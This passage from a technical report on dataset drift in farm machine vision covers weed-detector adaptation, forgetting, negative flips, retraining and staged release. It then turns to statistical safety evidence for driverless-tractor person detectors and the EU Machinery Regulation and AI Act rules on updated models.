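| Cotton | CottonWeedDet12 | 0.318 | 0.423 | Not run | 0.945 |
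| Soybean | CottonWeedDet12 | 0.188 | 0.369 | Not run | 0.945 |
| CoFly | CottonWeedDet12 | 0.143 | 0.063 | Not run | 0.945 |

Self-distillation raised the score in seven of the nine cases, but the score usually started very low and remained too low to be useful. Alignment never raised it by more than 0.01. Both methods made results worse from cotton to soybean, the only case where the unadapted model already worked fairly well.

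A company with no labels would probably get worse results from adaptation than the researchers did, because they used labelled validation images from the target field to pick the best-scoring version of each adapted model. They chose the unadapted models without those images, and the unadapted cotton model still beat both adapted versions on soybean.

The experiments do not show why adaptation did harm. The team used default settings, and better ones might have helped. But alignment pushes both fields towards the same mix of features even if they contain different shares of weeds, and tuning may not fix that. Suppose 30% of plants are weeds in the cotton images and 10% in the soybean images. A detector that is perfect on cotton flags 30% of the plants there. If alignment makes the two mixes identical, the detector also flags 30% of the plants in the soybean images, and at least two-thirds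 of those are crop plants.

In self-distillation, the student can learn the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher misses pigweed half hidden under soybean leaves, the student learns to treat such plants as background, and the teacher then moves towards the student. However, the teacher's initial accuracy doesn't predict the outcome. Self-distillation nearly doubled the soybean model's score on CottonWeedDet12, where the teacher started at 0.188, but it lowered the cotton model's score on soybean, where the teacher started at 0.578. The adapted models also trained for 10,000 more steps with the cotton labels, which could explain part of that loss. Running those steps without adaptation would show how much of the loss comes from the extra training.

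Deng and colleagues also had little success with unlabelled images from a new domain. They compared four methods in which a detector learns partly from its own labels. The best improved mAP50 by 2.6% when the unlabelled images came from the same domain as the labelled ones, but all four gained little or nothing when the unlabelled images came from the team's new camera platform. Saleh and colleagues did improve recall with a single round of pseudo-labelling, in which a trained detector labels new images and engineers then use those labels for training.

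Adaptation can therefore help, but engineers need labelled images from the new field to check whether it has. They can also use some of these images for fine-tuning.

### What five or 25 labelled images can do

The drone team also fine-tuned its models on small random samples of labelled images from the target field:

| Trained on | Target | No labels | 5 labels | 10 labels | 25 labels | All labels |
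|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | Soybean | 0.578 | 0.667 | 0.708 | 0.800 | 0.849 |
| CottonWeedDet12 | Soybean | 0.060 | 0.409 | 0.568 | 0.654 | 0.849 |
| CoFly | Soybean | 0.041 | 0.372 | 0.495 | 0.629 | 0.754 |
| Soybean | Cotton | 0.075 | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.094 | 0.351 |
| CottonWeedDet12 | Cotton | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.432 |
| CoFly | Cotton | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.081 | 0.413 |

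On soybean, five labelled images improved every model more than all the unlabelled images did. With 25 labelled images, the cotton model scored 0.800, compared with 0.768 for a model trained on the full soybean training set without the cotton images. On cotton, every model still scored below 0.1 with 25 labelled images. The number of labels a new field requires therefore depends heavily on the field, and engineers can't infer it from their experience with another crop.

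The choice of images also matters. When the CottonWeedDet12 model trained on five soybean images, its score averaged 0.409 with a standard deviation of 0.114 between samples, so an unlucky choice could have left it well below average. The labelling work also went beyond the five or 25 training images, because the team again used labelled validation images from the target field to pick the best version of each model.

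A model's score before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of its score afterwards. The model trained on CottonWeedDet12 scored only 0.015 on the cotton drone images before fine-tuning, but it gave the best result, 0.432, after fine-tuning on all the cotton labels. The soybean model started higher but finished at 0.351, slightly below the 0.374 of a model that had never trained on soybean. An engineer with plenty of labels should try several starting models, including those that score poorly before fine-tuning.

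Engineers can retrain a network with fewer labelled images by giving it more informative inputs. In *Real-time Semantic Segmentation of Crop and Weed for Precision Agriculture Robots* (2017), researchers trained networks on fields in Bonn, then retrained only the last layer on images from Zurich. A network that used extra representations of each image needed about 10 labelled images to match what a network using only the colour images achieved with 100.

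Retraining only the last layers is quick, but it can produce a less accurate model than full retraining. *Deep Learning Techniques for In-Crop Weed Identification* (2021) cites a test with 12 plant species in which partial retraining reached 91.35% accuracy and full retraining 93.64%, so the partially retrained model made over a third more errors. A manufacturer that trains in a data centre has little reason to accept the lower accuracy unless it needs the new model within hours.

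### Large plant models and the two-photograph update

Another approach is to start with a model trained on so many images that it can recognise most of what a new field contains. In *AgriField-40K*, Tzouras, Pegios and Nalpantidis (2026) collected 39,963 field images from 17 public datasets and discarded the labels. They hid three-quarters of each image and trained a general image model to predict the missing parts. To save computing, they froze the model's original weights and trained only adapters, small sets of new weights inserted between them. They then fine-tuned the adapters and a detector on labelled images of crops and weeds from Austria.

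The result was an mAP50 of 0.662, compared with 0.600 for the same design without the field images. But the gain depended on what the model had to predict. The version that scored 0.662 predicted features computed by DINOv3, a larger general model trained on about 1.7 billion images, while the version that predicted missing pixels scored only 0.608. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from DINOv3's broader training. Tzouras and colleagues also split the Austrian images at random, so 0.662 is only an in-domain score.

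Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company, makes much bolder claims for its Large Plant Model. Its LaserWeeder is a 20-foot-wide implement that kills weeds with lasers. *AI-powered LaserWeeder scans 150 million images to identify weeds* (Loria, 2026) reports that the model was trained on 150 million labelled images, which more than 175 machines collected in over 100 crops and 15 countries. Brett Goodwin, the company's vice president of marketing, told Loria that a LaserWeeder can start weeding immediately in a crop it has never been in before.

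If the machine handles a plant badly, the grower can correct it with a feature called Plant Profiles. The grower selects two or three images of the plant on an iPad and uploads them. Goodwin said the images become part of that grower's tailored model and the machine's behaviour "changes immediately".

Goodwin did not explain the mechanism, but this would be very fast for ordinary retraining. The machine could get the same effect without changing the network's weights by comparing feature vectors, the lists of numbers that the network calculates from images. Suppose the vector for a tagged thistle is (0.9, 0.2) and the vector for the crop is (0.3, 0.8). A new plant at (0.8, 0.3) is 0.14 from the thistle and 0.71 from the crop, so the machine treats it as a thistle. This works only if the network gives the two plants clearly different vectors. If ryegrass and wheat had nearly the same vector,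 tagging ryegrass as a weed would make the lasers hit wheat too.

The evidence in Loria's article comes from the company, and the article gives no precision or recall for any field. The drone experiments make the idea plausible, since five labelled images raised one model's score from 0.060 to 0.409 on soybean, but 25 images barely helped on cotton. A convincing test would use a crop missing from the 150 million images. Researchers would count the weeds missed and the crop plants hit before and after tagging, and repeat the test with images chosen by different growers.

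Plant Profiles would handle one kind of concept shift well. A grower who decides to keep clover could tag it as a plant to leave. Drift detection could not have discovered that decision. But the machine starts using the change without anyone testing it on other plants. The LaserWeeder can hit up to 10,000 weeds a minute, so if a careless tag meant that 1% of its targets were crop plants, it would kill up to 100 of them a minute.

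Carbon Robotics still retrains its model, since it says the model keeps improving as machines send in new images. If the profiles are stored vectors, a new version of the model would calculate different ones, so the company would have to recompute every profile from the grower's original photographs.

### How a model forgets August while learning June

Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce the error on the new images. If those images all come from June, nothing in the calculation preserves what the model learned from images taken in August, so the model may lose it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

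*Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) gives an example with PlantVillage leaf photographs. Ordinary training on new data raised accuracy on that data from 0.787 to 0.810 but lowered accuracy on the original data from 0.847 to 0.694. The loss outweighs the gain if the old conditions make up more than about 13% of future work. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for accuracy on the original data.

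The usual defence is replay, in which engineers keep some old examples and mix them with the new ones during training. An update that harms performance on August images then raises the loss. *Latent Replay Detection* (2026) compares methods for teaching an object detector new classes in stages. It reports forgetting scores of 85.3% for plain fine-tuning, 72.1% and 76.8% for two methods that discourage large changes to the model without storing examples, and 54.2% and 48.6% for two replay methods. Replay helped most, but substantial forgetting remained.

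Replay suits conditions that recur. *Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation via Discrepancy-Weighted Experience Replay* (Xu, 2025) describes a replay method that consistently improved traffic detectors through repeated cycles of day and night. Farm seasons also recur, but at intervals of a year.

De Monte, Dalle Pezze and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Consolidation with Label Propagation for Continual Object Detection*, point out that stored images may contain unlabelled objects of a class that engineers add later. If thistles became a target in 2026, annotators would have to draw boxes around the thistles in any image from 2024 before replaying it. Otherwise, the replay would teach the detector to ignore thistles.

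Sometimes a company no longer has the old images, for example because a farmer has asked for their deletion. *Non-exemplar class-incremental learning for continual plant diagnosis* (2025) presents a method that stores no examples. After learning 30 categories in stages, it had an accuracy of 70.27%, compared with 63.80% for the best earlier method. Its forgetting score was still substantial at 17.80%, but lower than the earlier method's 24.80%.

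Training on new images does not always cause forgetting. Tran, Ud Din and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Continual Learning for Medicinal Plant Identification*, repeatedly updated a model with new photographs of the same 2,719 species. Accuracy on a fixed set of test images rose by about 10.5 percentage points with plain fine-tuning and 5.6 with replay. But the model had started with 20 images per species and an accuracy below 10%, so almost any further training would have helped. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a repeat with a fully trained model. A commercial weed detector starts with much higher accuracy, so an update could reduce it by more.

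Forgetting is mainly a danger for machines that learn on the farm and for companies that fine-tune on new images alone. A manufacturer that retrains on its whole archive avoids forgetting in this strict sense, but the new model will still make some mistakes that the old one did not.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of all *N* test cases that change in this way:

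$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i \text{ and } \hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\right]$$

Suppose an update raises a sprayer's accuracy from 95% to 96%. On a million plants, the results might be:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 930,000 | 20,000 |
| Old model wrong | 30,000 | 20,000 |

The update fixes 30,000 errors and introduces 20,000 new ones, which raises accuracy by one point. An update that fixed 10,000 errors and introduced none would have raised it by the same amount, so the gain in accuracy alone is not enough to tell how many errors an update fixed or introduced.

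Negative flips occur even when engineers retrain the same network on the same data. Training starts from random weights, so two runs can reach the same accuracy with different mistakes. Yan and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Update | Old error | New error | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, new training run | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
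| Same data, with focal distillation | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Twice the data, trained from scratch | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| Twice the data, fine-tuned from the old model | 28.58% | 24.92% | 3.28% |
| Twice the data, fine-tuned with focal distillation | 28.45% | 24.91% | 2.39% |

Doubling the data reduced the error by nearly five percentage points, but for about 40 in every 1,000 images, the new model was wrong where the old one had been right. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) similarly reports that retraining on old and new data together leads to a high rate of these errors, called negative flips, and proposes blending the old model's weights with the new one's.

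Focal distillation, the method in the table, adds a penalty for differing from the old model:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\alpha + \beta\cdot\mathbf{1}(\hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i)\right] D_i$$

*D*<sub>i</sub> is the distance between the two models' outputs for image *i*. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for a given distance is six times as large on an image that the old model got right as on one it got wrong. The new model is therefore freer to depart from the old model's mistakes than from its correct answers.

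Adding classes makes the problem worse, because the new classes compete with the old ones. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, report a negative flip rate of 9.15% on the original ImageNet classes after an ordinary update with more classes. Their method raises the new classes' scores during training and removes the increase afterwards, which forces the model to separate the old classes by a wider margin. Together with a form of focal distillation, this cut the rate to about 6%. A manufacturer adding a few weed species to a long list should see fewer flips than this, but they would tend to affect the weeds that most resemble the new ones.

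If every missed weed does the same damage, a new error matters no more than an old one. A farmer should then prefer whichever model misses fewer weeds, and focal distillation can be the wrong choice. When Yan and colleagues trained from scratch on twice the data, focal distillation lowered the flip rate from 3.98% to 2.85% but raised the overall error from 23.65% to 24.77%.

New errors matter more when people have adapted to the old ones. A farmer who knows that the sprayer misses thistles near the hedge can treat them by hand, but won't know to look for grasses that the updated model has started to miss. New errors also matter more when they are concentrated on a few farms. If 10,000 of the 20,000 new errors occurred in one kind of field, with 50,000 plants in total, accuracy there could fall by as much as 20 percentage points while the average improved. In a driverless tractor, a single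 negative flip may mean failing to detect a person whom the old model would have detected.

### When to retrain

Engineers can retrain a model on a schedule, in response to an alarm, or when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. *Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek et al., 2024) lists periodic, performance-based, data-driven and on-demand retraining.

A yearly update schedule suits farming because engineers can collect labels during the season, then train and test over the winter. John Deere already announces some new abilities by season. According to AgWeb's *John Deere Announces Updates to See & Spray*, first-generation machines will gain support for canola and, for broad-leaved weeds only, barley in 2027. But drift that begins in May goes uncorrected until the following spring, and the loss of accuracy can be large. *DINOv3 Meets YOLO26 for Weed Detection in Vegetable Crops* (2026)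 cites a study in which a detector's mAP50 fell to 0.815 in a new season, after several detectors had scored at least 0.957 within one season.

More frequent updates are not necessarily better. Tran and colleagues recommend retraining after every second batch of new photographs, which halves the computing, and say it performs about as well as retraining after every batch. But they ran out of memory when they tried retraining after every batch, so they have no result to compare. Their software also discarded the skipped batches, which a manufacturer would have no reason to do.

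Alarm-based retraining responds faster, but someone has to decide how large a change should trigger it. Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, found that the statistical distance between old and new driving images correlated with a classifier's accuracy, but they left the choice of threshold to later work. The speed of the response also depends on how long labelling takes. An agronomist may need several days to label the images, in addition to the three or four days Blue River needs to train and test a model. A model retrained after an alarm in Mississippi in May might arrive too late for that field, but in time for farms further north.

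Letting the old model label the new images would save those days, but its mistakes would enter the training set. Abbassi and colleagues tried to prevent this in factory systems that inspect printed wooden sticks and glass bottles. They discarded images on which the model had low confidence, then images that looked very different from the original training set. Fewer than 9% of the wrongly labelled images got through, and accuracy on recent production data improved by up to 14%. But the second filter limits what such a system can learn. A newly arrived weed looks different from the training images, so the filter would tend to discard the pictures needed to train the next model.

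A cost rule compares what an update would save with what it would cost. If drift costs farmers *d* dollars an acre, the update recovers a share *r* of that loss, and *A* acres remain to be sprayed this season, retraining is worthwhile when

$$r\,d\,A > C$$

where *C* is the cost of labelling, training, testing and release. Suppose drift costs $0.50 an acre, an update would recover 60% of it, and *C* is $120,000. With a million acres left, the update saves $300,000 and is worth making now. With 200,000 acres left it saves only $60,000, so the company might wait until winter and count next season's acres too. The estimate of *r* should include the damage from negative flips.

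This rule is unsuitable for a safety function. If a tractor's detector starts to miss people at dusk, the manufacturer shouldn't weigh injuries against labelling costs. It can immediately stop the tractors from working at dusk, then take the time it needs to test a new model.

### Releasing the new model in stages

Before release, engineers should compare the old and new models on the same labelled images, separately for each crop, growth stage and camera. Suppose they test 10,000 weeds and the new model raises recall by one point:

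| Test images | Weeds | Newly found | Newly missed | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean, early | 4,000 | 160 | 40 | +3.0 points |
| Soybean, late | 1,000 | 20 | 15 | +0.5 points |
| Cotton, early | 4,000 | 110 | 45 | +1.6 points |
| Cotton, late | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | −9.0 points |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 200 | +1.0 point |

Tran and colleagues propose releasing a new model only if it is at least as accurate as the previous one on a fixed test set. This model would pass, although it is much worse in late cotton. A better rule would limit the drop in accuracy for each group. The company could also release the new model for soybean and early cotton and keep the old one for late cotton.

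A small group of test cases may show no new errors even if the updated model makes them. If engineers stage 300 encounters between a tractor and a person, and the new detector misses nobody the old one found, the true rate of such misses could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

The next step is silent running, in which the new model processes images on working machines while the old one still controls the nozzles. A sprayer's computer has little spare processing time during a pass, so it may have to run the new model on only a sample of images, or after the pass. Engineers then look at the plants on which the two models disagree.

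This makes labelling far more efficient. Suppose the models disagree on 5% of plants, and agronomists label 500 of those disagreements, chosen at random. If the new model is right on 300 and the old one on 200, the new model is better by about one percentage point over all plants, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. Labelling 500 plants chosen at random from the whole field would give a margin of about two points, too wide to tell whether the update helps. Weeds that both models miss don't appear among the disagreements, so estimating recall still requires a random sample of all plants.

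Silent running, in which the new detector runs alongside the old one without controlling the machine, is especially useful for driverless tractors. Engineers can find every moment when the old detector stopped the tractor and the new one would not have, then check whether a person was there.

After that, the company can give the new model control of a few machines and add more in stages. It should choose these machines at random within each region, crop and camera type, because farmers who volunteer may have better-kept equipment or easier fields. It should also keep comparing them with similar machines that still run the old model. Otherwise it could mistake the effects of a wet week for a fault in the update, or miss a real fault because of the weather.

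A small first stage usually finds only common faults. If an update fails on one machine in 100, the chance that a release includes at least one failing machine is 18% with 20 machines and 87% with 200. The company also has to leave enough time between stages for failures to become visible. Surviving weeds may take a couple of weeks to show, so two days between stages would be too short.

If the new model fails, the machines should return to the old one. A sprayer may have no mobile signal when this happens, so it should keep the old model on board, along with the matching thresholds and image-processing settings. Restoring the model alone could make matters worse. If the update also changed the white balance, for example, the old model would receive colours it was never trained on.

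## Whether a safety approval survives a change in the data

Before selling a driverless tractor, a manufacturer has to show that the machine will stop for people. The evidence comes from tests of one model under certain conditions. Clothing, weather, cameras and software all change afterwards, and some of these changes make the test results irrelevant.

### The safety argument in four premises

The argument for the tractor's person detector runs as follows:

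1. The test encounters represent the conditions in which the tractor works.
2. The detector missed people rarely enough in those tests.
3. The tractor works only within stated limits, such as daylight and a maximum speed.
4. The model installed on the tractor is the one that engineers tested.

If all four are true, the detector should rarely miss people at work. Different changes break different premises:

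| Change after approval | What is no longer true |
|---|---|
| Pickers arrive in hooded rain suits that no test included | The tests represent the work |
| Encounters at dusk become far more common than in the tests | The tests represent the work |
| Annotators find people in the test videos whom they had overlooked | The measured miss rate was low enough |
| A farmer keeps the tractor running after dark | The tractor stays within its limits |
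| Engineers retrain the detector on new images | The installed model is the tested one |
| A firmware update alters the white balance | The installed system is the tested one, though the model is the same |

Retraining leaves a version number and a release date that an inspector can check, but there is no such record when people near a tractor start wearing rain suits. The tractor still runs its approved software within its approved limits, but the approval no longer covers people dressed this way.

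ISO 21448 is a car industry standard that covers harm caused by a system in which nothing has broken. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard's chain of causes to a network that has never been trained on a certain kind of stop sign. When a car meets one, the network fails to recognise it, and the car may drive on. This sequence can stop at any step before harm occurs. The network might mistake the sign for another that also means stop, and a person whom a tractor's detector misses might be standing outside the tractor's path. Accidents are therefore a late and unreliable sign that the tests no longer represent the conditions in which the machine works.

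### What 3,000 faultless trials show

Suppose engineers stage 3,000 encounters between the tractor and a person, and the detector misses nobody. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. Setting that to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001$$

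The trials therefore support a miss rate below about 0.1%. For a large number *n* of trials without a miss, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. One miss in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and the engineers would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second miss, to bring it back to 0.1%.

A miss rate of 0.1% may not be low enough. If 1,000 tractors each meet someone in their path 20 times a season, they will fail to detect a person about 20 times that season. To support a rate of one in a million, engineers would need three million trials without a miss, far more than anyone could stage.

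The trials also have to be separate encounters. A camera that takes ten frames a second records 3,000 frames in five minutes. If those frames show 30 walks past the tractor, the frames from each walk share the same person, clothes and light, so the evidence is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. Thirty faultless trials support only the claim that the miss rate is below 9.5%.

The same arithmetic shows how a good test result can become inadequate when conditions change. Suppose 2,970 of the 3,000 trials took place in full daylight and 30 at dusk. For dusk alone, the upper limit on the miss rate is again 9.5%. This matters little while one working encounter in 100 happens at dusk. But if that share rises to half in autumn, the trials can't rule out an overall miss rate of nearly 5%. The detector may be exactly as good at dusk as it always was, but the engineers need more evidence about dusk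 for autumn work than they did for summer.

A retrained detector starts with no trials. Engineers can replay the recorded encounters through it, which is much cheaper than staging new ones, but each replay is valid only until the old detector stopped the tractor or the new one would have, whichever comes first. Passing also becomes weaker evidence as engineers test more detectors on the same recordings. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a miss. If engineers try 20 such detectors, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

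A season without incidents on one farm provides almost no evidence that a tractor is safe. Even if the tractor met 20 people and stopped for all of them, its miss rate could still be 14%.

### Detecting people among crops

The best-known farm evidence comes from *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2018), for which Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues filmed people from a tractor and a pickup truck among apple and orange trees. Their benchmark has about 76,000 labelled images of people and 19,000 images without any. Vegetation hid many of the people, and some were in unusual poses. The team tested three leading detectors from research on city pedestrians and found that their success in cities did not carry over directly to orchards. A good score on street scenes was therefore poor evidence that the tests represented orchard work.

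In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, also from 2018, Pezzementi and colleagues tested person detectors on degraded images. They used stereo depth to add realistic haze and loss of focus, since both depend on an object's distance. Some detectors failed badly after changes a person would barely notice, so a detector that passed its tests can still fail on a dusty afternoon that looks much like the test conditions.

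Test obstacles can also give misleading results. A draft of ISO 18497, the safety standard for automated farm machines, defined a barrel-shaped object that a machine had to detect reliably. In *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines in Agriculture*, Steen, Christiansen and colleagues (2016) trained a network to find that object. Its precision was 99.9% in row crops and 90.8% in grass, but it did not detect people in the same images. A barrel is a reasonable stand-in for a person if the sensor is a laser that responds to size and distance, but a trained camera model can learn to detect only the barrel.

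These detectors are old. Current ones are surely better at finding people, but still need to be tested in conditions like those they will be used in. Manufacturers do not appear to have published miss rates for the person detectors on commercial tractors, so outsiders cannot check how those rates change from one season to the next.

### Operating limits

Engineers can set operating limits that keep a tractor out of conditions they have not tested. These limits work best when the tractor can check them without a learned model. For example, a tractor can enforce a ban on working when the sun is less than ten degrees above the horizon, because it can calculate the sun's height from its clock and position. It can enforce a rule requiring good visibility only if something on the tractor measures visibility.

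Limits cost working time. Pottinger's tractor planted until around midnight, and a daylight limit would have ended its day several hours earlier.

They also can't cover every detail. Abrecht and colleagues argue that engineers can describe operating conditions only in broad terms, such as weather, road features and kinds of road user, because the possible combinations of finer detail are practically infinite. Their example is the electric scooter, which appeared on streets after researchers had assembled many of the standard datasets. Detectors would generally label scooter riders as pedestrians. On a farm, a limit could rule out using the machine at dusk, but engineers would be unlikely to think of ruling out a new colour of rain suit.

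### A second type of sensor

A laser scanner measures distance and does not need to recognise what it has found. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe how this works on a factory robot. The robot compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that the laser senses, and stops if the obstacle is too near. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

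$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

For a tractor that reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, *d* is about 10.5 metres at 20 km/h and 3.3 metres at 10 km/h.

The rule holds whatever the person is wearing, but a laser also senses maize leaves, tall grass and fence posts. Ferreira and colleagues make this objection for cars, which would be nearly useless if they stopped for every sensed object. The rule is more practical for tillage after harvest, when little stands above the soil, than for work in a tall crop.

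Two sensors also protect less than simple multiplication suggests. Suppose the camera misses one person in 1,000 and the laser one in 100. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters. Now suppose that heavy dust, present in 1% of encounters, causes about half of each sensor's misses:

| | Camera misses | Laser misses | Both miss, if independent within each row |
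|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, 99% of encounters | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.00025% |
| Heavy dust, 1% of encounters | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| All encounters | 0.1% | 1% | 0.025% |

The combined miss rate is one in 4,000, about 25 times the simple estimate. If dusty encounters became twice as common after a dry spring, the rate would nearly double. The second sensor makes the safety argument less dependent on the camera model, but engineers still have to know how often the conditions that cause both sensors to fail occur.

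### Monitors that reject unfamiliar images

A run-time monitor checks the detector while the tractor is moving. Fleet-wide drift alarms detect trends over many images, but a monitor has to act on one image, or a few, before the tractor reaches a person. Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors by whether they examine the image, the network's internal features or its output. They too warn against relying on the network's own confidence.

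*DeepAnomaly* (Christiansen et al., 2016) shows how a field's uniformity can help in detecting obstacles. The method uses a network's features to learn what an ordinary stretch of field looks like, then marks anything different as a possible obstacle. It detected people better than a standard detector of the time at 45 to 90 metres, and about as well at under 30 metres. Because it looks for anything that is not field, it doesn't need examples of people in every kind of clothing. However, it relies on the field looking like those it has learned, and a new crop or a flooded patch could make everything seem unusual.

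Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how well they catch wrong answers, because an image's unfamiliarity is not a reliable sign of danger. For example, if leaves hide a person almost entirely, the image looks like any other picture of an orchard, so a monitor that measures unfamiliarity would not flag it.

The monitor can also stop the tractor needlessly. At ten frames a second, one camera records 648,000 frames in an 18-hour day. If the monitor wrongly rejected one frame in 1,000, and each rejection stopped the tractor, it would stop every 100 seconds on average. Engineers could require three rejected frames in a row before a stop, but at 20 km/h the tractor travels about 1.7 metres in that time. This would also prevent fewer needless stops than it might seem to, because one patch of glare can spoil many consecutive frames.

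### Stopping when unsure

Unlike a car on a motorway or a drone in the air, a tractor can usually stop where it is without creating a new danger. It can also slow down first. Going from 20 to 10 km/h cuts the stopping distance by more than two-thirds, so the detector gets a closer view of a person before the tractor has to brake.

This defence works only if some part of the system detects the uncertainty. If the detector misses a person and reports an empty field with high confidence, the tractor continues at full speed. Dataset drift can also weaken the defence by causing frequent false alarms. A monitor that gave two false alarms a day in the spring trials might give 20 in a dusty August, even if the detector hasn't missed anyone.

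### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes agricultural tractors that fall under Regulation 167/2013, the EU's approval law for tractors, but not machinery mounted on them. A driverless weeding robot that isn't legally a tractor is therefore covered as machinery. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a retrofit kit, because the exclusion also applies to systems and components designed for tractors. The OECD's *AI in agriculture*, which draws on interviews from December 2024 to May 2025, recommended official guidance on how the EU's AI and machinery laws apply to farm machines.

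The Machinery Regulation's list of higher-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machines with such systems built in, but only with respect to those systems. According to a European Parliament summary, a third party must assess every product on this list. Ordinary devices for detecting people are on a second list with different procedures, so whether an outside body has to examine a detector can depend on what "self-evolving" means.

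Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and certification, reads the phrase broadly. It holds that a trained model has already evolved during training, and that the resulting unpredictable behaviour appears in use even if the model learns nothing more. On a narrower reading, a frozen model does not evolve. Some of the wording favours this reading, since the regulation refers to hazards from a machine's "intended evolution" during its lifecycle and to a machine's "learning phase". But weed detectors perform worse in new fields, and a manufacturer may be unable to predict where a frozen model will fail, which supports Intertek's practical point.

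Several requirements help to show that the installed model is the tested one. The machine must be able to identify its safety software at any time and must collect evidence of any change to it. Logs of safety software versions must be kept for five years after each upload. Self-evolving systems must also record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning, so a person detector could rarely be allowed to retrain itself on the farm.

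The regulation is weaker on updates made by anyone other than the manufacturer. It defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. If a contractor retrains a weeding robot's person detector and the new model misses more people, the risk has risen, but the remedy may be to reinstall the old model. Because that involves neither new guards nor extra stability measures, the retraining may not count as a substantial modification. The definition fits physical alterations, such as welding a crane onto a machine, better than changes to training data.

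A manufacturer's planned annual retraining falls outside the definition, even if the new model is worse. The safety requirements still apply to the product, and a manufacturer with a type-examination certificate must tell the issuing body about changes that could affect conformity. Dataset drift does not count as a modification of any kind, because nobody has modified the machine.

### The AI Act and the change of July 2026

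The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, deals more directly with changing models. It imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee or plan and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

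Such a plan for a person detector might have engineers retrain the same network each winter and release it only after it has gone 3,000 new encounters without missing a person, spread over specified kinds of light, clothing and crop. A new type of camera would fall outside the plan and need a new assessment.

The Act also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. This is its main provision for dealing with drift, because it applies even if the software never changes. Providers must also report serious incidents, but if the detector misses someone who then steps out of the way, there may be no incident to report, so monitoring has to find those cases by other means.

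None of these duties now applies directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's list where separate product laws set the requirements. In exchange, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), reports 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, and describes the change as a way to avoid overlapping rules.

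| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force and moves machinery |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to safety components of products that remain directly covered, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply |

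Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the move leaves workers with a gap in protection until 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on technical standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not contain.

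Moving machinery out of the AI Act did not create all of the gap. The Act's high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply to machinery, and the Omnibus also postponed them to August 2028 for the products that stayed under the Act. The move did make the content of the future rules uncertain. In those rules, the Commission must reflect the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, accuracy, quality management, monitoring and incident reports. But the instructions it was given do not list the article on reassessment and planned changes, so the Machinery Regulation's awkward definition of substantial modification could remain in force.

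The forklift example also shows a limit of the Machinery Regulation's logging rules. The required records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. They could help an inspector work out why a detector missed someone, but these provisions don't give a driver or a safety representative the right to see them.

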